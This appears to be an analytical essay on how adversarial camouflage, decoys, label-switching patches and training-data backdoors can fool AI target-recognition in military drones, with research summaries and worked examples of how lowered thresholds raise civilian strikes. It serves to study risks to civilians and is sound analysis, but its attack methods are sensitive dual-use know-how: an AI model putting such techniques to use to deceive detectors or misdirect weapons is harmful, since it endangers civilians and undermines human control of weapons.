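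They suggest combining results from a single camera too, by enlarging and shrinking each image and running models trained for different apparent sizes. A slight reduction in size defeated their own patch, so a pattern might well fail at one of these sizes. They also calculate that if a pattern worked in 99 percent of video frames, the software would still identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. This treats the frames as independent, but a pattern that works in one frame will usually work in the next, so the gaps between detections could be much longer.

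All of this adds expense, weight and computing load. The RAND scenario spreads its sensors across a surveillance force, where cost matters less than it does on a $6,000 drone. A small drone could realistically carry a thermal camera, and Marijan said that Ukrainian drones reportedly already do, but imaging radar is harder to fit.

The obvious response is a disguise that works against more than one sensor. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, told France 24 that the striped paint's success would depend partly on whether the Russians combined it with thermal camouflage. Combining them is possible but loses much of paint's appeal, because a crew can restripe a truck cheaply, while insulation, heated decoys and radar reflectors cost more and take longer to change, which gives the other side more time to retrain.

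### DARPA's field exercises

Most of these defences, like the attacks, were tested in simulations or on edited images. DARPA's *SABER* (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) page states that nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, so the risks to military systems remain "largely unknown". The effect of the striped trucks is also unknown, so they don't clearly contradict this.

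DARPA's SABER programme is meant to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes 24 months of repeated exercises with autonomous ground and air systems. Repetition matters because a single test can't show how well either side adapts. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* lists the planned stages as four months of preparation, nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, then a similar stage with drones and a final review.

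Nathaniel Bastian, who manages DARPA's SABER programme, told SIGNAL Media that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model. An attacker can also target the sensors, the data links or the process that produces updates. The programme's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) treats tampering with the software environment in which a model runs as a valid attack. An army that retrains its models every week depends heavily on that environment, and an opponent that can corrupt an update does not need to change its camouflage.

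The work is still at an early stage. The software company Kitware (2026) announced in May that it had won a two-year, $4 million SABER contract to develop software and take part in field tests.

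## Two views of what a fooled weapon does

A disguise may work only for the few weeks before the other side retrains its software. Researchers disagree about what a fooled weapon does in that time. Some expect it to hold fire, waste someone's time or destroy a decoy. Others expect some fooled weapons to kill people nobody meant to attack.

### The case that fooled systems fail safe

A weapon that selects its own targets can attack only what its detector finds. If stripes hide a truck from the detector, the weapon flies on, nobody is killed, and the weapon's owner loses a chance to destroy the truck.

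Where people review every detection, as in the scenario by Zhang and colleagues, false targets would not kill bystanders, even though they look more dangerous because they give the weapon something extra to attack. At worst, a large number of them would make the US force ignore its own software, which would be a serious military loss.

Zhang and colleagues assumed this without testing it. They studied only hiding attacks, partly for lack of time and resources and partly because the sponsor preferred it, and left decoys to later research. Their conclusion that adversarial attacks pose less risk than academic papers imply therefore applies only to hiding attacks.

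A decoy may draw fire if nobody checks the detection. But if a missile hits one of the outlines Russia painted on its bases, which RFE/RL describes as lures, it damages only empty concrete.

*AI and Autonomy in War*, a report by the American defence research organisation CNA, argues more broadly that common fears about autonomous weapons don't match the technology or overlook that armies use weapons as one part of a larger process. It judges the risk of civilian casualties and friendly fire from these commonly discussed problems to be low.

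CNA also doubts that a person at the trigger is much of a safeguard. In the main combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war, friendly fire caused 17 percent of US casualties. CNA puts more trust in earlier checks. From 2009, for example, planners for the international force in Afghanistan studied the normal pattern of life in an area before an operation. If planners send a weapon only where there are no civilians, it cannot attack civilians even if its detector is fooled.

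NSCAI, a US government commission on AI and national security, argued that AI weapons could reduce accidental attacks if armies design, test and use them properly. That condition is harder to meet when an enemy keeps inventing camouflage patterns that the tests didn't include.

### Weapons steered onto the wrong people

The Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), by the international-law researcher Jonathan Kwik, opens with a fictional massacre. An occupying army guards a town with sentry guns that automatically recognise enemy soldiers. The guns have never mistaken a villager for a soldier until one Friday, when they shoot dozens of people on their way home from the market. All the victims were carrying toy turtles handed out by a vendor. The enemy had made the toys with a pattern that the software misclassified as a rifle. Public outrage forces the occupier to withdraw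 all the guns.

Kwik lists six things that an army might gain from such tricks.

| Aim | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hide soldiers | Patches on uniforms make soldiers invisible to an autonomous tank | The tank holds fire |
| Gain legal protection | Special sunglasses make the tank label soldiers as Red Cross staff | The tank holds fire |
| Cause friendly fire | Tampered training data make the tank see its own side's tanks as hostile | The tank attacks its own side |
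| Turn fire on civilians | Toy turtles pass for rifles | The guns kill civilians |
| Exploit rules that protect civilians | A surveillance system reports dozens of imaginary civilians around a military target | The army holds fire |
| Destroy trust | The owner fears that the weapon is malfunctioning | The owner withdraws it |

In three of the six examples, nobody fires at the disguised target, as the fail-safe argument predicts, although soldiers who can walk up to a tank unnoticed can also destroy it. The friendly-fire example relies on tampering with training data, not on anything painted or printed. Only the turtle example involves both a physical disguise and the killing of people who should have been safe.

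However, a disguise can get civilians killed even if its maker has no wish to harm them. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, imagines an army that wants an enemy swarm to waste its shots and doesn't care whether they hit a tree, a barrel or a bus. He calls this an "agnostic false positive". The army could make the enemy's system fire at buildings by hanging inconspicuous banners on them. Each hit would use up enemy ammunition, but if the buildings are blocks of flats, it may also kill residents.

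Kwik draws a parallel with the Second World War, when false British intelligence reports led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. People chose those targets, so this kind of deception can fool human judgement too.

An attacker who can tamper with the training data can also plant a backdoor, which makes the model respond in a chosen way to a particular trigger. The model works normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor. In one experiment that Kwik cites, adding one pixel to the corner of a picture made a network classify any digit as an eight. On a battlefield the trigger could be a painted mark, and every weapon that used the same model might react to it.

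The turtle massacre is fiction, and Kwik presents the other military scenarios as things that armies could do, not as things they have done.

### The turtle and the rifle

The toy turtle comes from a 2017 experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern that made Google's image classifier label it a rifle with about 90 percent certainty. Turning the turtle around did not change the label. The turtle has become the standard example in this debate, and even Zhang and colleagues mention it at the start of their largely sceptical report.

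The experiment showed that a physical object can produce a specific false label with high confidence from many angles, so a confidence threshold does not protect against that kind of error.

Its relevance to weapons is more limited. The classifier gave one label to a whole photograph in which the turtle was the main object, and the MIT team had full knowledge of the model. A sentry gun would have to find a small toy in the hands of someone walking, and the toy might be only a few pixels wide in the camera's image.

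The gun would also have to be programmed to fire on the label "rifle" alone. Kwik writes that the massacre could happen with current technology. That is plausible only if an army fields a gun with such a simple rule and the enemy can copy its model or build a good substitute.

Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, cite the turtle alongside another laboratory result, in which slight changes to pictures of school buses made a network label them ostriches. They argue that a human operator would never make this mistake, and that human control can therefore act as a "fail-safe".

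A weapon that mistakes a school bus for an ostrich has no reason to attack it. The error becomes dangerous if the software was supposed to detect the bus and call off a strike on something nearby, as with the ambulance in the farmyard. The turtle is more worrying because misidentifying a harmless object gives the weapon a reason to fire.

Amoroso and colleagues also warn that an attacker could interfere with the information people use to supervise a weapon. In one study, researchers altered a picture of a truck so that the software still labelled it a truck, but the only explanation shown for that label was the cloudy sky. An operator who saw that explanation might reject a correct detection, and other false explanations might make an incorrect detection look convincing.

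### Why unfamiliar images are hard to predict

The fail-safe argument relies on strange-looking objects getting low scores. They often do, but the way a network calculates its scores doesn't guarantee it.

Consider a simple classifier with only two labels, "tank" and "tractor". It gives them raw scores a and b, then converts these into a probability:

p(tank) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If a hazy picture produces raw scores of 3 for "tank" and 2 for "tractor", the probability of "tank" is 73 percent. If a painted pattern exaggerates the features that the network responds to and doubles both scores, the probability rises to 88 percent. Tripling them gives 95 percent. The probability rises even though the object may look no more like a tank to a person. The formula does not measure how different the picture is from the training data, and the classifier cannot output "neither".

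In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scharre (2016) cites a case of such overconfidence in which networks labelled pictures that looked to people like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 percent confidence. A detector has some protection against this because its training includes a lot of empty background that it learns to ignore.

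A commander can anticipate many human errors. For example, a soldier is more likely to mistake a tractor for a tank in a blizzard, so the commander can require a second look in bad weather. Kwik points out that a network may cope with heavy snow but fail because of a bumper sticker. The network has learned statistical associations, some of which usually give the right answer but have nothing to do with what makes a vehicle a tank.

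Scharre argues that complex autonomous systems may behave predictably and safely in most conditions, but that nobody can check their behaviour in all of them. This limit matters more against an opponent who deliberately looks for the conditions nobody checked.

### How far one error can spread

The damage also depends on how long a weapon can act on its mistake. Scharre compares four weapons that hunt radars, two of them hypothetical drones. He assumes that all four could use the same sensor and software, and so could make the same error.

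| Weapon | What a person decides | What a recognition error could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a missile that flies for about four and a half minutes | Which known or likely radar to attack | One wrong strike close to the intended target |
| Harpy, a single-use weapon that can search for more than two and a half hours | Which area to search | One wrong strike anywhere in that area |
| Drone that asks for approval | Whether to attack each target | One wrong strike if the person approves it |
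| Fully autonomous drone with several missiles | Which area to search | Wrong strikes until it runs out of missiles |

Like the Harpy, an attack drone that destroys itself on impact can hit only one wrong target. But armies launch such drones in groups, and the drones may share the same software. Scharre argues that copies of a program can all make the same mistake, which thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do. The operator can stop launching more drones but may be unable to recall those already in the air, especially if they have no radio link, as with the group that attacked Zaporizhzhia.

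Shared software also spreads harmless errors. If a pattern hides a truck from one drone, it may hide it from the whole group.

Scharre, like Amoroso and colleagues, values a person as a fail-safe, but he doesn't claim that people prevent every error. In 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in separate incidents, neither involving a disguise, even though people were in the loop. He argues that the operators limited the damage by regaining control before the system could shoot down many more.

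### Roads with civilian traffic

Misidentification is a more serious risk in Ukraine's attacks on Russian supply lines because, as RFE/RL notes, military and civilian vehicles share some of the roads. *Ukraine has wrecked more than 100,000 Russian vehicles by hitting the roads* (Mukhina, 2026) gives an idea of the campaign's scale, though the figure comes from a Ukrainian outlet and doesn't show how many strikes relied on recognition software. Still, in a campaign of that size, misidentifying even 1 percent of targets would mean hitting about 1,000 wrong vehicles.

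On such a road, even a hiding attack can endanger civilians, because a drone that misses a military truck may keep searching. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 military trucks and 900 civilian ones use a road. The detector reports 90 percent of the military trucks and mistakes 2 percent of the civilian ones for military trucks. Stripes then cut the share of military trucks it reports to 30 percent.

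| Military trucks | Military trucks reported | Civilian trucks reported | Civilian share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90 | 18 | 17% |
| Striped | 30 | 18 | 38% |

The stripes don't change how the detector treats any civilian truck. But if each drone searches until it finds something to attack, and nobody checks its choice, the share of strikes that hit civilian trucks more than doubles. The effect disappears if the drone gives up after a fruitless search, and shrinks if an operator can recognise and reject the civilian trucks.

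A spokesman for Ukraine's Brave1 told RFE/RL that drone strikes are "always authorized by a human", but that doesn't seem to have been true of every Ukrainian operation. Toggweiler, in *Ukraine*, reports that a Ukrainian unit killed Russian soldiers and destroyed a truck with autonomous drones in a test two years earlier. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely.

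### When an error looks deliberate

The political effects of a strike on the wrong vehicle may depend on whether the other side believes it was an error. In July 2026 the Russian state outlet Vesti published two explanations for Hornet attacks on civilian vehicles. The first appears in *Эксперт Селезнев рассказал, зачем ВСУ бьют дронами по гражданским авто* (Belkin, 2026), which quotes a military commentator who said that Ukrainians often attack civilian cars on purpose when they can't find a better target, to avoid wasting the drone.

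Eight days later, Feshchuk (2026), in *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*, quoted a Russian drone designer who blamed the software, saying it had full control over the choice of target and might hit even a bus full of children. These are wartime claims from Russian state media, and neither man's account is reliable evidence of what Hornets do. But they show how easily the side under attack can present the same kind of strike as either a crime or a malfunction.

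Scharre explains why a denial may not help. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real first strike would involve more than five and reported a malfunction. He was right. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the satellite alarm. Soviet leaders could have called Washington on the hotline, but a denial would not have helped them judge whether the attack was real, because the United States would have denied it either way.

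Scharre's reasoning about missile warnings also applies to a fooled weapon that hits a neutral country's ship. The army that fired it would call the strike an accident, but so would an army that had attacked deliberately. The army could add that an enemy disguise had tricked its software, but the neutral country couldn't quickly check that claim. Investigators in Kwik's story need weeks to trace the massacre to the turtles, while a government in a crisis may have to respond within hours.

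Scharre also considers an autonomous drone on patrol during a tense period before any fighting has begun. It might correctly identify an enemy radar and attack it even though no commander had decided to start a war. Perfect recognition would not prevent such a disaster.

Other organisations share the concern about escalation. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* warns that soldiers who don't fully understand how a system can fail might inadvertently escalate a conflict, though it expects that many military AI projects will never be fielded. EFF, an American digital-rights group, is most worried about interactions between opposing sides' systems, which it considers impossible to model.

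Scharre compares such interactions to the stock market crash of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent within minutes and automated trading made the fall worse. Regulators can require exchanges to halt trading when prices drop too fast, but no outside authority can halt the fighting in a war that way.

These comparisons are suggestive, but neither Petrov's false alarm nor the market crash involved camouflage or a weapon that chose its own target. The escalation argument is also weaker in Ukraine, where the two armies are already fighting a full-scale war, than in a standoff between states at peace.

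### Two questions that divide the views

The deaths in Zaporizhzhia don't settle the dispute. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the attack the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). But neither The Insider nor Meduza mentions a disguise, and the drone seems to have killed people because it failed to get around a building.

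Much of the disagreement depends on which errors disguises produce. If they nearly always lower a real target's score, the main danger to civilians is that the weapon will attack something else instead. But if they often create high-scoring false targets or wrong labels, a weapon may attack people directly because of the disguise.

The other question is what can stop an error from leading to a strike. Zhang and colleagues assign this role to human reviewers, and CNA would add checks before the weapon is launched. If a drone selects its own target and has no radio link, only its software and any limits its operators set before launch can prevent a mistaken strike.

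## Which errors the experiments produce

Most experiments on adversarial camouflage seen from the air have tried to make a detector miss something, so they provide little evidence about false targets and wrong labels, the errors most likely to make a weapon fire at the wrong thing. A few researchers have looked for those errors, and found that printed patterns often made detectors report an object that wasn't there, but seldom the one the designer wanted. One team made a detector label cars as buses. In a later experiment, every attempt to get hostile boats labelled as civilian failed.

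### Why most results are misses

The attacker in these studies is usually an army protecting its own equipment, so hiding is the natural goal. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022), for example, describes patches meant to hide aircraft. Woo and Lee state that their attack aims to lower the detector's confidence, not to change the label it assigns. Zhang and colleagues left false targets to later work.

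Other errors may have occurred in these experiments without appearing in the results. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) tested a 3D-printed car 180 millimetres long in front of photographs projected onto a whiteboard, and reports that the camouflage succeeded in every test. A detection was counted only if its score was above the threshold and its box matched the car closely enough, so a confident box around a small part of the car would have counted as a success for the camouflage.

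Van Etten designed 18 of his 24 patches only to suppress detections, two only to confuse the label (for example, by making the detector label a car as a truck), and four to do both. He scored them all by the drop in F1, which counts a car labelled as a truck as both a missed car and a false truck. The two patches designed only to confuse the label cut F1 from 0.55 to 0.49 and 0.29, but he doesn't report how many vehicles changed label.

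| Study | Error sought | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Adhikari and colleagues | Missed aircraft | Lower average precision |
| Woo and Lee | Missed cars | Lower objectness and average precision |
| Xi and colleagues | Missed vehicles | Misses and wrong labels added together |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Missed vehicles | Vehicles lost, minus those lost with a control |
| *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* | Missed cars | No confident box in the right place |
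| Van Etten | Misses and some wrong labels | Lower F1 |

None of these measures shows how often a pattern made the detector report a vehicle on empty ground, or whether it changed the labels of nearby vehicles.

### Patterns that create false objects

The best evidence on false targets comes from *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019), which describes 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches, each 10 inches (25 centimetres) across. The researchers computed each patch to make one of three detectors report one of ten things, such as an apple, a suitcase or a person. Twenty volunteers photographed the patches with their phones in public places, indoors and outdoors. The team counted a false object if the detector drew a box that overlapped the patch and gave it a confidence score above 0.30.

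| Detector | Any false object, edited images | Any false object, photographs | Intended object, edited images | Intended object, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 77% | 38% | 24% | 11% |
| SSD | 65% | 17% | 9% | 2% |
| RetinaNet | 76% | 31% | 27% | 4% |

These figures include results for patches designed for a different detector. Faster R-CNN detected some false object in 43 percent of the photographs of patches designed for it, and the intended object in 17 percent.

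A drone programmed to attack tanks will ignore a false detection labelled "kite", so an army that wants to lure the drone needs the label to be "tank". In these photographs, the designers rarely got the label they wanted.

Some of the false objects probably had little to do with the computed patterns. Round patches often produced false detections of umbrellas, frisbees and doughnuts, and square ones produced televisions, books and kites. A plain coloured disc might have had some of the same effect, but Braunegg and colleagues did not photograph plain patches of the same size for comparison. They found that the false objects had about the same range of scores as the detectors' other reports, so raising the score threshold would not have removed only the false ones.

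The patches usually filled about 2 percent of the picture. In the simulated view from about 40 metres up that Shrestha and colleagues describe, a square patch would have to be about 7.6 metres wide to fill that share. That is too large for the roof of a truck, but an army could lay it out in a field. Size is therefore less of an obstacle for a pattern meant to create a false target than for one meant to hide a vehicle.

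Hartnett and colleagues at RAND came close to testing this, though they didn't set out to. When they pasted a 48-metre patch into satellite images, their detector reported many false objects inside it. They show example pictures but don't count the false objects. They never laid out a full-size patch in the desert. A patch that large would have been impractical on a Jeep but possible on open ground.

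Van Etten proposed almost exactly that experiment in 2022, to find out whether a simple pattern in an empty field could make a detector report a full parking lot. Nobody seems to have published such a test since. The aerial studies of 2025 and 2026 by Xi, Shrestha, Woo and their colleagues all tried to make detectors miss objects that were present.

There is even less evidence on false targets in radar images. Randomly scattered corner reflectors did not lower the detector's mean average precision in RAND's simulation. Many high-confidence false detections of vehicles would normally have lowered it, so this detector probably doesn't often mistake a single bright point for a vehicle. However, Zhang and colleagues did not report the number of false targets or test reflectors arranged in the shape of a vehicle.

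A transmitter could do more than a reflector. A device called a digital radio frequency memory records a radar's pulses and sends back altered copies, which can put false information anywhere in the radar image. Zhang and colleagues expect this to fool people as well as software, so they see no reason for an enemy to limit it to patterns that fool only AI. They add that the operator would have to track the radar very accurately, and they left the method to a separate study.

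### Patterns that change the label

The strongest evidence for a class-swap attack on a detector comes from road traffic. In *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch*, Shapira, Bitton and colleagues (2022) designed a patch for a car's bonnet that made YOLO label the car a bus. They imagined a driver using it to get bus priority at a smart traffic light. They report success rates above 90 percent in both edited video and physical trials, and also demonstrated the patch on a real car.

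Making the detector label a car as a bus was harder than hiding the car, because while the program was adjusting the patch, the car's label could change to something other than "bus", or the detector could stop detecting it. The program therefore tracked every candidate box that overlapped the car in the original picture, whatever the box's current label. The attacker needed a few minutes of video from the camera, or from another with a similar view, and had to know only that the detector was one of several common models.

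The result shows that a patch can change a detector's label without hiding the object. Applying it to aerial recognition would require a test, because a traffic camera is fixed and fairly close to the road, while a drone moves and films a vehicle from many heights and angles.

Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, tried a similar attack on a military problem, the detection of uncrewed explosive boats. Such boats have struck warships and ports in the Black Sea and merchant ships in the Red Sea. He trained three detectors to recognise them in pictures taken from shore, then pasted computed patches onto the hulls to make the detectors label a hostile boat as a fishing boat or a pleasure craft.

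None of the 420 attempts made the detector label the hostile boat as a fishing boat or pleasure craft. The patches hid the boat in 18 to 29 percent of cases when the attacker had the detector or a closely related one, and in 5 to 8 percent when the detector had an unfamiliar design. In those cases the detector reported no civilian boat in its place, which can happen in YOLO when a label change is incomplete.

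The 420 attempts are weaker evidence than 420 independent trials would be, because they reused about three dozen pictures. If each picture counts as one trial, a true success rate of up to about 8 percent is still compatible with no successes. The detectors' training data also included few labelled fishing boats, and no pleasure speedboats labelled as such in pictures from shore. A patch may more easily trigger a label that the detector has learned well, such as "bus", which could explain part of the difference from the traffic experiment.

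Both Reifschneider and the Norwegian frigate researchers tried to make something military look civilian. If that works, the weapon doesn't fire. The reverse error, mistaking something civilian for a military target, endangers civilians more directly, but none of these experiments tried to make a detector mistake a civilian vehicle or boat for a military one. The MIT turtle did make a harmless object look like a weapon, but to an image classifier rather than a detector. An army also has less opportunity to put patterns on vehicles it doesn't own, though it could put them on the ground beside a road.

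### Ordinary camouflage and wrong labels

Nets and branches may cause more wrong labels than computed patches do. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on 303 photographs of real camouflaged vehicles.

| Vehicles in the test | Mean average precision |
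|---|---|
| No camouflage | 86.6 |
| All camouflaged vehicles | 56.8 |
| Branches and other foliage | 54.1 |
| Netting | 60.4 |
| Multi-spectral covers | 75.4 |

Multi-spectral covers are designed to work against several kinds of sensor, but the test images were ordinary photographs, so they test only how the covers look. The photographs also showed only four of the seven vehicle types in the camouflage test.

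The pictures were mostly ground-level close-ups, and the vehicles were usually still easy to see. Stein and colleagues therefore think the main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart rather than finding them. Six of the seven vehicle types have a turret, a barrel and tracks. Foliage and nets break up the outline, while multi-spectral covers mostly leave the shape alone, which fits the smaller drop with those covers.

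If they are right, ordinary camouflage can unintentionally cause a dangerous error. The seven types include the Russian T-90 tank and the German Leopard 2, which Ukraine uses. A detector that confused the two might direct fire at its own side. However, Stein and colleagues don't report which types the detector confused, and average precision doesn't separate wrong labels from misses and badly placed boxes. All 15 types were military, so the test also couldn't show whether a net makes a tank look like a farm vehicle or a farm vehicle look like a tank.

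The detector improved when the team used an AI image editor to add camouflage to its training pictures. The best version scored 69.9 on the camouflaged vehicles, which closed less than half of the gap.

### What hiding patches do besides hiding

A patch meant to hide one object can also affect whether a detector finds others. In the RAND team's edited satellite images, the patch made the detector miss real objects outside it and report false ones inside. Hartnett and colleagues compare the patch to a decoy that draws attention away from the real objects in the scene. When they pasted the same patch into photographs taken from aircraft, the detector still reported false objects, but it also found the real vehicles nearby.

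This could be the most serious side effect for civilians, because a patch laid next to a tank might also hide an ambulance parked there, as in the farmyard example. No aerial experiment described here recorded how a patch affected the detection of nearby civilian vehicles.

Some patches produced double boxes around RAND's Jeep, which was a milder error. A commander might think there were two vehicles, or send a second drone after a target that the first had destroyed. A tracking program could also lose the Jeep if the number of boxes kept changing.

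Some errors had nothing to do with the patches. The satellite-trained model often labelled the Jeep a building when no patch was present, although it still drew a box around the Jeep in most frames. If the team had filmed only the patched Jeep, it could have mistaken this error for a successful class-swap attack.

A patch meant to hide a vehicle can instead make it easier to recognise. Both of the computed decals that Shrestha and colleagues tested helped a segmentation model outline their box truck more completely, as did a plain grey square. The model seems to have needed some detail on the roof, which the decals supplied, to recognise the roof as part of a vehicle.

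### Disguises in war

Some wartime disguises are meant to produce a wrong label without a computed pattern. According to Reifschneider, the Houthi movement in Yemen has used fishing boats as camouflage in confirmed attacks on shipping. Some boats carried dummies to make them look crewed. The boats resembled those that fish off that coast every day, so they could mislead a lookout as well as a camera, and the attackers didn't need to know anything about the software.

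That makes the disguise more practical than a hull patch, but it doesn't show how often the disguise fools software. Reifschneider assumed, without testing, that a detector would label a converted fishing boat as civilian. The disguise also endangers real fishermen, because a crew attacked by one fishing boat has a reason to fire on the next.

Results from dummy launchers and aircraft in Ukraine are similarly hard to interpret. A missile fired at a wooden launcher shows that the decoy fooled a person or software, but a count of such missiles doesn't show which. Until recently, human operators chose almost all the targets for drones on both sides, so most earlier successes would be evidence that decoys fool people. The same is true of inflatable tanks and bombers painted on tarmac if an analyst picked them out of a satellite image. To learn whether decoys fool software, an investigator would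 need the drone's recorded detections, or a captured model to run on pictures of the decoy.

An army that wants to create a particular false target will probably do better with a decoy than with a computed pattern. A wooden launcher is built to look like a real one and so to be labeled "launcher", while the MITRE patches produced their intended label in at most 11 percent of photographs on any detector.

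### Counting the errors that matter to civilians

A study could report these errors with little extra work. It would need to film scenes with civilian vehicles and empty ground as well as the disguised target, and record every label the detector gives.

Suppose researchers film 100 scenes, each containing one military truck, one ambulance and a stretch of empty ground, and test two patterns on the truck.

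| What the detector reports | No pattern | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military truck, correctly labelled | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Ambulance, correctly labelled | 85 | 84 | 40 |
| Ambulance labelled as a military truck | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Military truck on empty ground | 2 | 2 | 20 |

Each pattern hides 60 of the 90 trucks that the detector would otherwise find, so the two would appear equal in a study that measured only missed trucks. But pattern B also makes the detector label 15 ambulances as military trucks and miss many more ambulances. Any weapon that relied on the detector's labels would therefore be far more dangerous to the people in those scenes.

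The researchers would also need a size-matched control and results at several thresholds.

Detecting rare errors requires many more scenes. If a system labels 1 percent of civilian vehicles as military, a study needs about 300 independent observations for a 95 percent chance of seeing the error at least once. Repeated frames of the same ambulance aren't independent, and the tests by Shrestha, Du and their colleagues each used only three vehicles.

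Reifschneider shows that the effect on civilians can be measured, at least at sea. He tested a defence that compares a boat's apparent type with its movement, so that a "pleasure craft" heading for a port unusually fast raises an alarm. To simulate attacks, he took recorded approaches by civilian vessels off the US coast and replaced the last part with a run towards the target. The check on closing speed caught 94 to 95 percent of simulated direct attacks by supposed pleasure craft at 15 to 20 knots. Combined with a second check on speed alone, it raised an alarm on 12.3 percent of real approaches by pleasure craft, compared with 4.9 percent for all civilian vessels.

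## How a wrong detection leads to a strike or is stopped

On a road used by both military and civilian trucks, stripes that do no more than hide military trucks from a drone's software can still raise the share of strikes that hit civilian ones, because a drone that misses a military truck may keep searching and mistake a civilian truck for a target. The risk is greatest where military traffic is rare, and it grows if the operator responds by making the software less strict about what counts as a target.

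### One military vehicle in 20

In a hypothetical example, a road carries 50 military vehicles and 950 civilian ones. A drone's software scores each vehicle as a possible military vehicle and accepts it as a target if the score is above a threshold. At first the software accepts 90 percent of the military vehicles and 2 percent of the civilian ones. The other side then paints stripes on its trucks, which cuts the share of military vehicles accepted to 30 percent. The operator lowers the threshold, and the software now accepts 70 percent of the military vehicles and 10 percent of the civilian ones.

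| Situation | Military vehicles accepted | Civilian vehicles accepted | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain trucks | 45 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 30% |
| Striped trucks | 15 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 56% |
| Striped trucks, lower threshold | 35 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 73% |

An error rate of 2 percent sounds low, but this road carries 19 civilian vehicles for every military one. The number of civilian vehicles accepted for each military one is

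19 × (civilian acceptance rate / military acceptance rate)

With plain trucks this is 19 × 0.02 / 0.90, or 0.42. The stripes cut the military rate to a third, so the result triples to 1.27. The lower threshold more than doubles the military rate but multiplies the civilian rate by five, raising the result to 2.71. A better detector might lose less when the operator lowers its threshold, but the civilian share will rise whenever the civilian rate grows by a larger factor than the military rate.

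For a drone that searches until it accepts something, the civilian share is also the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle. Of 100 such drones, about 30 would attack civilian vehicles when the trucks are plain, 56 when they are striped, and 73 after the change of threshold. A drone checks an average of about 16 vehicles before accepting one when the trucks are plain, and 29 when they are striped. Most of the extra vehicles are civilian, and the drone could mistake any of them for a target.

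A weapon that checks only one assigned vehicle is much safer. If a person picks out a military truck and the software fails to confirm it, the weapon aborts and no other vehicle is at risk. The software's false alarms matter only when the person has picked a civilian vehicle by mistake. If that happens in 5 of every 100 missions, the 2 percent false alarm rate leads to one wrong strike in 1,000 missions, with or without stripes. The lower threshold raises this to five in 1,000.

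US policy makes nearly the same distinction. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A drone programmed to attack any military truck on a road is therefore autonomous.

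The protection disappears if software assigns the target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should cover command software that selects targets and directs weapons to them, because people still apply it mainly to the drone or munition. Otherwise, a munition could appear limited to one assigned target even though a detector had chosen that target.

### The pressure to accept more

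In the example, lowering the threshold reduces the share of drones that hit military vehicles from 44 to 27 percent. But the example ignores battery limits, which could give the operator a reason to lower the threshold anyway. If each drone can check only 25 vehicles, the results for 100 drones are as follows.

| Situation | Hit a military vehicle | Hit a civilian vehicle | Find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
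| Plain trucks | 57 | 24 | 19 |
| Striped trucks | 26 | 32 | 42 |
| Striped trucks, lower threshold | 26 | 71 | 3 |

Lowering the threshold here more than doubles the civilian hits without adding any military ones. An operator who counted only attacks would see them rise from 58 to 97 and might conclude that the change had worked. A drone that has no radio link and destroys itself on impact sends back no images that would reveal the mistake.

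With a shorter search, in which each drone can check only ten vehicles, the lower threshold does increase military hits, from 13 to 20 per 100 drones, but it also increases civilian hits from 16 to 55. A commander being attacked with what the trucks carry might be tempted by the seven extra military hits, especially if he didn't know the civilian figure.

Directive 3000.09 leaves room for this kind of choice. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended strikes to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it explicitly rejects achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking. That is reasonable for an army, but the directive gives no number for an acceptable level. Instead, it makes a senior official responsible for ensuring that minimum thresholds for risk and reliability are set.

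### Thirty chances a second

So far each vehicle has had one chance to be accepted or rejected, but video provides many. RAND calculates that at 30 frames a second, a pattern that fails in 1 percent of frames allows one detection every 3.3 seconds. Zhang and colleagues consider that often enough for a clever program to track the vehicle accurately.

False alarms also accumulate over frames. If the software mislabels a civilian truck as military in 2 percent of frames and acts on any single frame, it will accept the truck as military after 1.7 seconds on average. A rule loose enough to detect the hidden truck would therefore also misidentify almost any civilian truck that stayed in view. That may be tolerable where people review the detections, but a drone that attacks by itself needs a stricter rule.

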